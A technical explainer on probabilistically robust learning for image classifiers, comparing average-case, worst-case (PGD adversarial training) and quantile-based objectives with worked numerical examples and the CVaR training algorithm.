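# Probabilistically robust learning: training on a quantile of the loss instead of the worst case

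## Training on average and on worst-case perturbations

Probabilistically robust learning trains a classifier to give the right answer on most small changes to each input, rather than all of them. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* as a compromise between ordinary and adversarial training. Ordinary training minimises the average error on unaltered examples. It produces accurate classifiers, but an attacker can fool them with changes too small to see. Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst small change to each example, which makes a classifier much harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Probabilistically robust learning sets a small share of the changes to ignore and trains against the rest.

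### Classifiers, losses and perturbations

A classifier is a function h that assigns a label to an input. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the input x is a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The label y is one of ten classes, such as "frog" or "truck". A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average over a test set is the error rate. The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so its slope doesn't show how to adjust a network. Neural networks therefore train on a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss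 of about 4.6.

A perturbation δ is a change added to the input. The perturbation set Δ contains the allowed changes, usually all those of size at most some radius ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual radius is 8/255, which means that each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture can rise or fall independently by up to 8 of the 255 levels, or about 3% of the range. A picture of a frog still looks like a frog after any such change. The set is a cube with the original picture at its centre. The perturbation distribution r describes how likely the different changes in Δ are when they arise at random, and most authors take it to be uniform over the cube. Adversarial training requires only the set, but any claim about "most" perturbations also requires the distribution.

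### Three objectives

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the formal name for ordinary training. Given N training examples, it looks for the classifier h that minimises

(1/N) Σ ℓ(h(xⱼ), yⱼ).

This average stands in for a quantity that nobody can compute, the expected loss on fresh examples from the same source.

Noise augmentation, which Robey and colleagues date back to 1992, replaces the loss on each example with its average over random perturbations:

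(1/N) Σ E[ ℓ(h(xⱼ + δ), yⱼ) ], with δ drawn from r.

Adversarial training replaces it with the largest loss anywhere in the perturbation set:

(1/N) Σ max ℓ(h(xⱼ + δ), yⱼ), with δ ranging over Δ.

Suppose a network gives the correct label probability 0.9 on a picture and over 99% of the cube, but only 0.01 over the remaining 1%. Under ERM, the loss for this picture is about 0.1. Under noise augmentation it is 0.15, only slightly higher, because the bad region has so little weight in the average. Under adversarial training it is 4.6, and it would be the same if the bad region were a millionth of the cube.

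Trained networks show the same contrast. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a search for the worst perturbation. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, Robey and colleagues measured 94.38% clean and 1.25% adversarial accuracy for ERM. When they drew 100 random perturbations per image instead of searching for the worst one, the ERM network still got 91.31% right. Noise augmentation reached 94.21% clean and 1.08% adversarial accuracy, so it gave no protection against an attacker. Surprisingly, it didn't improve accuracy under random noise either, at 91.15%. Adversarial training raised adversarial accuracy to 47.07% but lowered clean accuracy to 84.38%.

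### Approximating the maximum

No one can evaluate the loss at every point of a cube in 3,072 dimensions, so adversarial training depends on a search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the core of their training method. It starts from a random point in the perturbation set and repeats the step

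x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ) ).

The gradient ∇ₓ ℓ shows, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising it would raise the loss. Each step moves every number by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings any number more than ε from its original value back to that limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels each, with ε set to 8 levels. After the search, the network's weights take one ordinary training step on the perturbed picture, and the process repeats with the next batch. The seven search steps add seven gradient computations to every weight update.

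Danskin's theorem justifies this alternation for smooth functions, because a small step against the gradient at an exact maximiser lowers the maximum. The theorem does not strictly apply here, since neural networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

It is harder to tell whether PGD gets near the true maximum. The loss is not a concave function of the perturbation and has many separate peaks, so a search that climbs uphill may stop at a low one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The peaks lay far apart, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based methods will seldom do much better, though, as they concede, it does not rule out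 an isolated higher peak.

Accuracy measured against an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Current leaderboards use AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, to make these measurements comparable.

### What adversarial training costs

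Robey and colleagues give three reasons for a compromise between average-case and worst-case training: adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, its inner maximisation is hard to solve, and it may need far more data.

Early experiments already showed that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the drop grows with the perturbation radius. Their ordinary network had 92.20% clean accuracy, which adversarial training reduced to 89.64% at radius 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. At 8/255, it raised adversarial accuracy from 0.00% to 41.93%. Mixing unperturbed pictures into the training batches at this radius raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered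 adversarial accuracy to 37.56%. With few training examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and reduced it only as the training set grew.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that for some data no training method can avoid the trade-off. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and one feature agrees with it 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, d in total, each almost pure noise with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted towards the label by a small amount η. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a mean 0.03 on the correct side of zero, so its sign predicts the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves that mean to 0.03 on the wrong side, which makes the same classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. They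 proved that any classifier on such data with clean accuracy 1 − δ has adversarial accuracy of at most 19δ (here δ is an error rate, not a perturbation). A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% adversarial accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and 95% adversarial accuracy. More training data does not remove the trade-off, because it is a property of the data distribution.

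Real photographs need not obey that model, and later results suggest that part of the early penalty came from the methods of the time. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 41 models whose exact architecture has a published ordinary accuracy fall short of it by 7.9 points on average. That average covers models from 2018 to 2024, and the best have done better. The most robust of them has 93.6% clean and 75.28% adversarial accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% in 2017 under a weaker attack. The ten most robust models are still about 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%. The average gap to the same architecture is larger on harder data, at 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 8.5 points on the large photographs of ImageNet,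 even though the ImageNet radius is only 4/255. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024.

Much of the improvement among the top entries comes with very large networks, and about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 entries also used additional training data. Small networks still face nearly the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as before. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports about 83% clean accuracy and 51% under AutoAttack for a small residual network trained with a method designed to soften the trade-off. Bunzel lists 93.02% clean accuracy for an ordinarily trained network of nearly the same design. Training a competing method, ReBAT, against a larger radius lowered its clean accuracy by three to four and a half points and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point.

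Using PGD for the inner maximisation multiplies the computation needed for each update. For deep networks, nobody can certify that PGD has found the maximum, so a network that resists it in training may still be vulnerable to other perturbations in the set. Mądry and colleagues also found that small networks trained against PGD could collapse into predicting a single class for every input, although the same networks learned the task well from unperturbed images.

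Learning theorists have constructed families of classifiers from which ordinary training can pick a good member with a finite number of examples, while no finite number is enough for adversarial training. These results concern the worst case over all possible problems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a milder effect in practice. In *PRBench*, their benchmark of 229 trained models on seven datasets, adversarial training increases the generalisation error, which is the difference between the loss on the training examples and the expected loss on fresh ones.

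### Constraints that may fail

Operations research uses chance constraints, which are requirements that must hold with at least a stated probability, to plan for something between the average and the worst case. Robey and colleagues trace the idea to *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958), which studied how to schedule heating oil production when the weather is uncertain and supplies must not fall below a minimum.

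Suppose a dealer has to fill a tank before winter. Customers burn 100,000 litres in a typical winter, no more than 130,000 in nineteen winters out of twenty, and 220,000 in the coldest winter anyone can imagine. A dealer who stocks for the typical winter runs out about every other year. Stocking for the coldest imaginable winter takes a tank more than twice as large, most of which will stand full for decades. The chance constraint

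P(demand ≤ stock) ≥ 0.95

leads to a tank of 130,000 litres. Giving up one winter in twenty saves 90,000 litres of storage, because a few extreme winters account for nearly all the difference between the cautious plan and the cheap one. The constraint puts no limit on the shortage in that twentieth winter: a dealer who falls 1,000 litres short and one who falls 90,000 short have broken it equally.

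Robey and colleagues apply this reasoning to perturbations, so the tolerated share of bad winters becomes a tolerated share of the perturbation set. They assume that a few rare perturbations cause most of the accuracy lost in adversarial training, and they cite work suggesting that adversarial examples occupy regions of very small volume. The model of Tsipras and colleagues shows how rare the harmful perturbations can be. The attack works because all 10,000 weak features move by 0.06 in the same harmful direction. If each feature instead moves by a random amount between −0.06 and 0.06, the movements nearly cancel, and their average has a standard deviation of about 0.0003, against a margin of 0.03. The classifier that almost always fails under attack is practically unaffected by random changes of the same maximum size, so it could meet a requirement that covers all but a tiny share of perturbations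 without losing accuracy.

The analogy with the dealer is limited because the weather does not depend on how much oil is in the tank, whereas an attacker studies the classifier before choosing a perturbation and can pick one from the share that the constraint does not cover.

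## Replacing the maximum loss with a quantile

Under the 0-1 loss, adversarial training treats an input as failed if even one perturbation in the set leads to a wrong label. Robey and colleagues relax this by asking how large a share of the perturbations does so. For an input x with label y, let

q = P[ h(x + δ) ≠ y ], with δ drawn from r,

be the probability that a random perturbation of x gets the wrong label. They fix a tolerance ρ between 0 and 1 and count the input as failed only if q is greater than ρ. Training then looks for the classifier that minimises the share of failed inputs,

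(1/N) Σ 1[ qⱼ > ρ ],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three pictures have q = 0, 0.005 and 0.2, where q is the probability that a random perturbation fools the classifier. Their losses are 0, 0.005 and 0.2 under noise augmentation. Under adversarial training they are 0, 1 and 1, because the second and third pictures each have some perturbation that fools the classifier. Under the new objective with ρ = 0.01, they are 0, 0 and 1. Reducing q for the third picture from 0.2 to 0.1 halves its loss under noise augmentation, but under the new objective its loss stays at 1 until q falls to 0.01.

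The same rule can score a finished classifier. Quantile accuracy, written ProbAcc(ρ), is the share of test inputs for which

P[ h(x + δ) = y ] ≥ 1 − ρ.

It equals one minus the objective above, computed on the test set. On MNIST, Robey and colleagues estimate the probability from 100 random perturbations per image, so an image passes at ρ = 0.01 if the classifier misclassifies at most one of the 100 perturbed copies.

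Quantile accuracy can distinguish classifiers that have the same accuracy under random noise. Suppose one classifier is right on every perturbation of 90% of the test images and wrong on every perturbation of the rest, while a second is right on 90% of the perturbations of each image. Both have 90% accuracy under noise, but ProbAcc(0.05) is 90% for the first and 0% for the second.

### From all perturbations to most of them

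Training a network requires a version of this rule for smooth losses such as cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues derive one by rewriting the maximum. The largest loss in the perturbation set is the smallest number that no loss exceeds:

the smallest t such that ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ≤ t for all δ in Δ.

They then weaken "for all δ in Δ" to "for all but a share ρ of them":

the smallest u such that P[ ℓ(h(x + δ), y) > u ] ≤ ρ.

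This number is the ρ-quantile loss. Robey and colleagues call it the ρ-essential supremum, and people in finance call it value at risk. (They first write the constraint as P[ℓ ≤ u] > 1 − ρ, which no u can satisfy at ρ = 0 because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their formal definition agrees with the form given here.) Probabilistically robust learning minimises the average ρ-quantile loss over the training examples.

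With the 0-1 loss, the general definition reduces to the original rule. If q is at most ρ, then u = 0 satisfies the constraint and the quantile loss is 0. If q is greater than ρ, the smallest u that satisfies the constraint is 1, so the quantile loss is 1.

The quantile is taken over the perturbations of each example, and the results are then averaged over examples as usual. A tolerance ρ of 1% therefore leaves out the worst 1% of the changes to each picture, not 1% of the pictures. A picture that the classifier gets wrong under every perturbation still counts as a full error at any ρ below 1.

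### An example with ten losses

Suppose a perturbation set contains only ten perturbations, all equally likely under r, and a network's losses on them are

0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.4 and 5.0.

The mean is 0.8 and the maximum is 5.0. At ρ = 0.1, one loss in ten may lie above the quantile. Only the loss of 5.0 exceeds 1.4, and any u below 1.4 has at least two losses above it, so the quantile loss is 1.4. At ρ = 0.2 it drops to 0.4, and at ρ = 0.5 to 0.2. From ρ = 0.7 upwards it is 0.1, the smallest loss in the list.

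If these are cross-entropy losses in a two-class problem, any loss above ln 2, or about 0.69, means a wrong label. Two of the ten perturbations then fail, so q = 0.2. The input counts as failed at ρ = 0.1 and as correct at ρ = 0.2. Between the same two tolerances, the quantile loss falls from 1.4 to 0.4, crossing 0.69.

The quantile does not depend on how large the losses above it are. Replacing 5.0 with 50 would raise the mean to 5.3 and the maximum to 50, but the quantile loss at ρ = 0.1 would still be 1.4. The heating oil dealer's chance constraint had the same limitation.

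At ρ = 0.2 the quantile loss is half the mean, so the quantile does not always lie between the average and the worst case. It can fall below the mean at small tolerances too. The network in the earlier example did badly on only 1% of the cube. Its average loss under noise was 0.15, but its quantile loss at ρ = 0.01 is 0.1, the same as its loss on the unperturbed picture.

The average loss puts a loose upper limit on the ρ-quantile loss, though the reverse is not true. At least a share ρ of the perturbations have a loss no smaller than the ρ-quantile loss, so the average is at least ρ times the quantile loss. At ρ = 0.1, the quantile loss can be at most ten times the average.

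### The ends of the scale

Robey and colleagues intend ρ to set the balance between average-case and worst-case performance. For a fixed classifier, the objective is easy to work out at each end of the range of ρ.

At ρ = 0, the quantile loss is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability zero, called the essential supremum. It can be lower than the maximum. If r is uniform over the cube, any single point or plane has probability zero, so a very high loss there doesn't change the essential supremum. For neural networks trained on cross-entropy, the two are normally equal because the loss is normally a continuous function of the input. A high loss at one point of the cube then means a high loss in a small region around it, and that region has positive probability under a uniform distribution. For the 0-1 loss the two can differ, though Robey and colleagues note that with a rich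 enough family of classifiers the best achievable values may still be the same.

In the conference version of their paper, Robey and colleagues state that if the perturbation distribution r is symmetric, setting ρ = 1/2 recovers the average loss over perturbations. This is not true in general. At ρ = 1/2 the quantile is the median, which equals the mean when the distribution of losses is symmetric, but a symmetric r does not ensure that it is.

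A linear classifier shows the difference. Let the label be +1 and the score be w·x, and let the loss fall as the score rises, as with the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−w·x)). A perturbation δ adds w·δ to the score. If δ is drawn uniformly from the cube, w·δ is symmetric around zero, so the median score is the unperturbed score w·x. Because the loss falls as the score rises, the median loss is the loss at the median score, which is the loss on the unperturbed input. The objective at ρ = 1/2 is therefore the same as that of ERM.

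The average loss under noise is larger than the median because the logistic loss is convex. Suppose the unperturbed score is 1 and noise changes it by −2, 0 or +2 with equal probability. The losses are 1.313, 0.313 and 0.049. Their median is 0.313, which equals the clean loss, and their mean is 0.558. This calculation agrees with an exact solution that Robey and colleagues derive for Gaussian data, which at ρ = 1/2 is the classifier with the lowest error on unperturbed inputs. With the 0-1 loss, ρ = 1/2 amounts to a majority vote over the perturbations, so an input with q = 0.3 has a loss of 0, compared with 0.3 under noise augmentation.

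As ρ rises towards 1, the quantile loss approaches the smallest loss in the perturbation set, as it did with the ten losses, rather than the noise average. Robey (2024), in the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, drops the claim about ρ = 1/2 and keeps the wording of the paper's first version, which concedes that the objective does not approach the noise average as ρ tends to 1. Both texts define the problem at ρ = 1 to be noise augmentation, and both call the mismatch harmless in practice because the useful tolerances are close to zero. That is a fair defence of the method, but it gives up the idea of a scale with the average at one end, since the quantile loss moves from the largest loss to the smallest as ρ goes from 0 to 1. The training algorithm does reach the noise average at ρ = 1, but only because it replaces the quantile with the tail mean, which is the average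 loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations.

### Norms and tilted losses

Two older formulas do run from the noise average to the essential supremum. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, raise each loss to a power, take the average and then undo the power:

( E[ ℓ(h(x + δ), y)^p ] )^(1/p).

This is the L^p norm of the loss, though Rice and colleagues write the exponent as q. At p = 1 it is the average loss over the noise. Larger exponents give more weight to high losses, and as p goes to infinity the norm approaches the essential supremum.

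The exponentially tilted loss has a similar effect:

(1/t) · ln E[ exp( t · ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ) ].

This formula tends to the average loss as t goes to 0 and to the essential supremum as t goes to infinity. Optimisation researchers have used it as a smooth substitute for the maximum since the 1970s. In *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) proposed it as a general tool for machine learning, but they averaged over training examples, not perturbations. They wanted to handle wrong labels, rare classes and groups that a model serves badly, and they left adversarial robustness to future work. Robey and colleagues apply the same formula to the perturbations of each example.

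For the ten losses, with mean 0.8 and maximum 5.0, the three objectives take these values:

| Objective | Mildest setting shown | | | Strictest setting shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L^p norm | 0.80 (p = 1) | 1.65 (p = 2) | 3.97 (p = 10) | 4.89 (p = 100) |
| Tilted loss | 0.80 (t → 0) | 0.92 (t = 0.1) | 2.79 (t = 1) | 4.77 (t = 10) |
| Quantile loss | 0.2 (ρ = 0.5) | 0.4 (ρ = 0.2) | 1.4 (ρ = 0.1) | 5.0 (ρ = 0) |

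With p ≥ 1 or t > 0, the norm and the tilted loss never fall below the mean, which makes them better-behaved interpolations than the quantile. They also depend on every loss in the list. Li and colleagues show that the gradient of the tilted loss is a weighted average of the individual gradients, with weights proportional to exp(tℓ). At t = 1, the loss of 5.0 gets 91% of the weight and the other nine share the rest. The gradient of the quantile at ρ = 0.1 is the gradient of a single loss, the one equal to 1.4.

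Robey and colleagues accept that both alternatives interpolate, but object that the objectives are hard to optimise and that p and t have no clear relation to how robust the resulting classifier is.

Measurements by Rice and colleagues support both complaints. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and a cube of radius 0.03, close to 8/255, they estimated the norm of the loss as 0.453 at exponent 1, 0.841 at 10, 2.718 at 100 and 4.991 at 1,000. PGD found an average loss of 18.142, so even at exponent 1,000 the estimate was little more than a quarter of the loss an attack could reach. For an adversarially trained network, the estimates rose only from 0.733 to 0.796 over the same range of exponents, while the attack reached 1.411. The exponent alone therefore does not indicate how close the norm is to the worst-case loss.

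These figures also roughly indicate how rare the worst perturbations are. If a region with a loss of 18 filled only 10⁻³⁰⁰ of the cube around each picture, that region alone would raise the norm at exponent 1,000 to about 9. Either the high-loss regions are even smaller, or the estimate of 4.991 is much too low. The estimate could well be too low, because rare high losses dominate the norm and random draws almost never hit them. With 500 random draws per picture, Rice and colleagues got only 1.216 at exponent 1,000.

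Their better estimate comes from a Markov chain, a random walk through the perturbation set. The chain starts by sampling from r and gradually shifts towards perturbations with high loss by following the gradient. The geometric mean of the losses along the way estimates the norm. On CIFAR-10, this took 50 samples per image, with ten gradient steps for each sample. They trained MNIST networks on the resulting objective with some success, but reported that the number of samples needed made training on CIFAR-10 much harder.

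The complaint about interpretation goes a little too far. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the loss reaches a level u is at most (norm/u)^p. If the norm at p = 10 is 0.2, the loss reaches 0.69 on at most about four perturbations in a million. A similar bound holds for the tilted loss, and *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) uses tilting to approximate value at risk. But a user can't choose p or t in advance to get a desired share of perturbations, because the right value depends on the losses of the trained network.

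The tolerance ρ, by contrast, is a share of perturbations and means the same for every dataset and every network, which makes ProbAcc(ρ) an easy standard to state. As a training setting, though, ρ is harder to interpret. Robey and colleagues chose t, the exponent of the norm and ρ by cross-validation, which means trying each value and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data. They tried six values of t between 0.1 and 50, exponents of 10, 100 and 1,000, and eight values of ρ between 0.01 and 4. A share cannot be 4, and the algorithm accepts that value only because ρ enters the computation as a coefficient. Larger values of ρ in training also tended to give higher quantile accuracy, the opposite of what the definition suggests. Robey and colleagues suspect that training is unstable when ρ is small.

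### What the choice of r commits the user to

The quantile depends on r, so a classifier can pass under one choice of r and fail under another. If the perturbation with loss 5.0 had probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the quantile loss at ρ = 0.1 would be 5.0. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) studies losses that depend only on q. It describes the setting as one with a "lazy adversary", who picks a perturbation set and a probability measure over it instead of searching for the worst case.

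The uniform distribution is a less neutral choice than it looks in thousands of dimensions, because almost all the volume of a cube or ball lies close to its surface. If the radius of the CIFAR-10 cube grows by 1%, from 8 levels to 8.08, its volume grows by a factor of 1.01 to the power 3,072, or about 2 × 10¹³. The old cube then makes up less than a trillionth of the new one. A classifier could be wrong throughout the old cube, right everywhere else in the new one, and still pass at the larger radius with any practical tolerance. This cannot happen with the maximum loss, because robustness at one radius implies robustness at every smaller one.

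A uniform r also puts very little weight on movement in any particular direction. For a Euclidean ball of radius ε in d dimensions, Robey and colleagues calculate how far out in a fixed direction one has to go before only a share ρ of the ball lies beyond. When d is large, the distance is approximately

ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d,

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. With d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.01, this comes to 0.042ε. In other words, 99% of random perturbations push the picture less than about 4% of the radius towards any given target. Suppose the classifier has a flat decision boundary at a distance of 0.1ε from the picture. An attacker needs only a tenth of the permitted radius to cross it, but fewer than one random perturbation in 50 million gets that far. At ρ = 0.01 the picture passes easily. Anyone who adopts a uniform r over pixel changes has thereby decided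 that such a boundary is acceptable.

Choosing a different distribution changes how much weight each perturbation gets. Rice and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise has no meaningful worst case, since a Gaussian perturbation can be arbitrarily large. A quantile of the loss still makes sense for such noise, because the tolerance excludes the extreme draws.

The meaning of ρ is more concrete when the perturbations have only a few degrees of freedom. Rice and colleagues also tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on random combinations of a horizontal flip, a rotation of up to 10 degrees, a change of scale of up to 10% and a crop of up to 4 pixels. On the first 1,000 test images, the average loss was about 0.45, the norm at exponent 100 was 4.636, and the highest sampled loss averaged 5.625. The norm was therefore 82% of the worst known loss, compared with 15% for the same exponent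 in the pixel cube. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the worst loss came from a gradient attack in the cube and from random search here. Even so, bad rotations and crops are evidently common enough in the set for random draws to find them, so training with a tolerance of 1% can exclude some of them and still cover the others. The user can also base r on evidence for these changes, such as how far cameras actually tilt, whereas no comparable record exists of how often each of 3,072 pixel values shifts by up to 8 levels.

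## How the quantile objective is trained

A network learns by following the gradient of its objective, but the gradient of the quantile loss is of little use. For the ten losses at ρ = 0.1, the gradient comes only from the loss of 1.4, so a training step does nothing to reduce the loss of 5.0. Once the loss of 1.4 has fallen below 0.4, a different perturbation sets the quantile and the gradient changes abruptly.

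Taking a quantile also does not preserve convexity. A convex function has a single valley, so a search that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest point. Suppose a model has one adjustable number θ, and its only input has two equally likely perturbations with convex losses θ² and (θ − 2)². At ρ = 1/2, one of the two losses may lie above the quantile, so the quantile loss is the smaller of them. It is 0 at θ = 0, rises to 1 at θ = 1 and returns to 0 at θ = 2. At the bottom of each valley, the loss is 0 on one perturbation and 4 on the other.

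### The tail mean

Robey and colleagues therefore train on the tail mean, which is the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations. People in finance call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and often prefer it to value at risk for the same reasons. In the example with two perturbations, the tail mean at ρ = 1/2 is the larger of θ² and (θ − 2)². This function is convex, and its only minimum is at θ = 1, where both losses equal 1. The tail mean is easier to minimize than the quantile, but minimizing it gives a different solution.

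For the ten losses, the tail mean at ρ = 0.2 is the average of 5.0 and 1.4. The two objectives compare as follows:

| Tolerance ρ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile loss | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Tail mean | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.46 | 0.8 |

The tail mean at ρ is also the average of the quantile losses at all tolerances below ρ. The quantile loss is 5.0 between tolerances of 0 and 0.1 and 1.4 between 0.1 and 0.2, so the average at ρ = 0.2 is again 3.2. Because the quantile loss never rises as the tolerance grows, the tail mean is never below it. Robey and colleagues cite a theorem that no convex upper bound on the quantile loss is tighter. They add that the tail mean equals the quantile loss at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1. At ρ = 1 this holds only because they use the noise average there by convention, since the actual quantile in the table is 0.1.

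A cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means a correct label, whatever the number of classes. The tail mean is an upper bound on the quantile loss, so if the tail mean for an input is below 0.69, the quantile loss is too, and at most a share ρ of perturbations can fail. The quantile loss can also be below 0.69 when the tail mean is not. At ρ = 0.2, the ten losses have a quantile loss of 0.4 but a tail mean of 3.2.

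Unlike the quantile loss, the tail mean depends on the size of the losses in the worst share ρ, and on nothing else. If the loss of 5.0 became 50, the tail mean at ρ = 0.2 would rise from 3.2 to 25.7. A heating oil dealer who planned on the tail mean would size the tank for the average demand in the worst winter out of twenty, instead of writing that winter off. So a network trained on the tail mean spends its effort on the very perturbations that the definition of probabilistic robustness allows it to get wrong. That may be a good thing for safety, but it is a different aim. (A later method, *PRASS*, uses another measure from finance, the entropic value at risk.)

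### Finding the tail without sorting

Computing a tail mean directly would mean finding the quantile first and then averaging everything above it. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 for investment portfolios does both at once:

tail mean = min over α of { α + (1/ρ) · E[ (ℓ(h(x + δ), y) − α)₊ ] },

where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The number α is a trial threshold. The formula adds to it the average excess of the losses over the threshold, divided by ρ.

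For the ten losses at ρ = 0.2, the expression in braces is 4.0 at α = 0, falls to 3.2 at α = 0.4, stays there until α = 1.4, and rises again to 3.5 at α = 2 and 5.0 at α = 5. Its slope explains the shape. Raising α slightly adds the same amount to the first term, and reduces the second by that amount times the share of losses above α, divided by ρ. The slope is therefore

1 − P[ ℓ(h(x + δ), y) > α ] / ρ.

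If more than a share ρ of the losses lie above α, the slope is negative and α should go up, and if fewer do, α should come down. The minimum is where the share above α equals ρ, so the best α is the quantile loss. In this example, any α between 0.4 and 1.4 minimizes the objective, since no loss lies in that range.

The formula is suitable for training because it contains only an average over perturbations, which random draws can estimate, and because it is convex in α for any network. The inner search is over one number per picture, whereas PGD searches 3,072 dimensions. The outer problem of choosing the network's weights is still non-convex.

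Papers differ in how they label the level of the tail mean. Robey and colleagues label the average over the worst share ρ with 1 − ρ, so their CVaR at level 0.95 is the mean of the worst 5%. *It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023), a geometric study of the method, uses ρ itself (written p), so the same quantity has level 0.05. In one place, Robey and colleagues give the ρ-quantile loss as the inverse distribution function of the loss at ρ, but by their own definition it should be at 1 − ρ. They also describe the tail mean as the average of all losses at or above the quantile, which is correct only for continuous distributions. For the ten losses at ρ = 0.1, that average would be 3.2 instead of 5.0.

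### The softened error

For the 0-1 loss, the tail mean depends only on q, the probability that a random perturbation fools the classifier. The loss is 1 on a share q of the perturbations and 0 on the rest. If q is at least ρ, the worst share ρ consists entirely of failures and its average is 1. If q is smaller, failures fill only a part q of the share ρ, and the average is q/ρ. The tail mean is therefore

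min( q/ρ, 1 ),

the softened error. Bungert and colleagues derive it from the formula with α. For a 0-1 loss, the expression to be minimised consists of straight pieces that meet at α = 0 and α = 1. Its value is q/ρ at the first of these points and 1 at the second, and the smaller value is the minimum.

At ρ = 0.01, the three pictures with q = 0, 0.005 and 0.2 have quantile losses of 0, 0 and 1, and softened errors of 0, 0.5 and 1. The second picture meets the tolerance, but its softened error is still above zero, so training continues to reduce its q. If the third picture's q falls from 0.2 to 0.1, its quantile loss and softened error both stay at 1. Cross-entropy doesn't stay constant in this way, because the losses on failed perturbations differ in size and their average falls as the network improves on them.

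The softened error, averaged over a dataset, is at least the share of inputs that fail at tolerance ρ, so an average of 0.05 on the test set means that at most 5% of the test inputs fail. At ρ = 1 the softened error equals q, the error rate under noise. As ρ shrinks towards zero, it approaches 1 for every input with positive q.

Bungert and colleagues point out that min(q/ρ, 1) is the smallest concave function of q that lies above the original step from 0 to 1. Its concavity lets them prove that a best classifier exists among all possible classifiers. They have no such proof for the step. In their example with two neighbouring data points, classifiers with ever more finely interleaved regions all count as perfect, but they do not converge to a definite classifier.

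### The training algorithm

Robey and colleagues turn the formula into a training procedure that alternates between the thresholds and the weights. Each training example j has its own threshold αⱼ. For each batch of B examples, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws M random perturbations from r and computes the loss on each perturbed copy of every example.
2. For each example, it counts the losses at or above αⱼ and estimates the slope of the formula as g = 1 − count/(ρM).
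3. It moves the threshold against the slope, αⱼ ← αⱼ − η_α · g, where η_α is a step size.
4. It repeats these steps T times, with new draws each time.
5. It then takes one ordinary training step on the network's weights, using the gradient of (1/(ρMB)) Σ (ℓ(h(xⱼ + δₖ), yⱼ) − αⱼ)₊, summed over the examples j and draws k.

In the last step, a draw with a loss below its threshold contributes nothing, and a draw with a loss above its threshold contributes its full gradient with weight 1/(ρM), regardless of how far the loss exceeds the threshold.

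The ten losses illustrate this if the same ten draws come up every time. Let ρ = 0.2, let the step size be 1.0 and let α start at 0. All ten losses are above 0, so g = 1 − 10/2 = −4 and α rises to 4. Now only the loss of 5.0 is above α, so g = 0.5 and α falls by 0.5 with each update until it reaches 1.0 on the seventh. Two losses are then above α, so g = 0 and α stops changing. The training step then follows the average of the gradients of the two worst losses, as it should. With T = 5, the search would stop at α = 2.0, and the training step would use only half the gradient of the worst loss.

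Robey and colleagues set M to 20 in their experiments, the largest of the five values they tried, because more draws made the networks more robust. They used a step size of 1.0 throughout. They chose T by cross-validation from values between 1 and 20 and found little improvement beyond ten updates.

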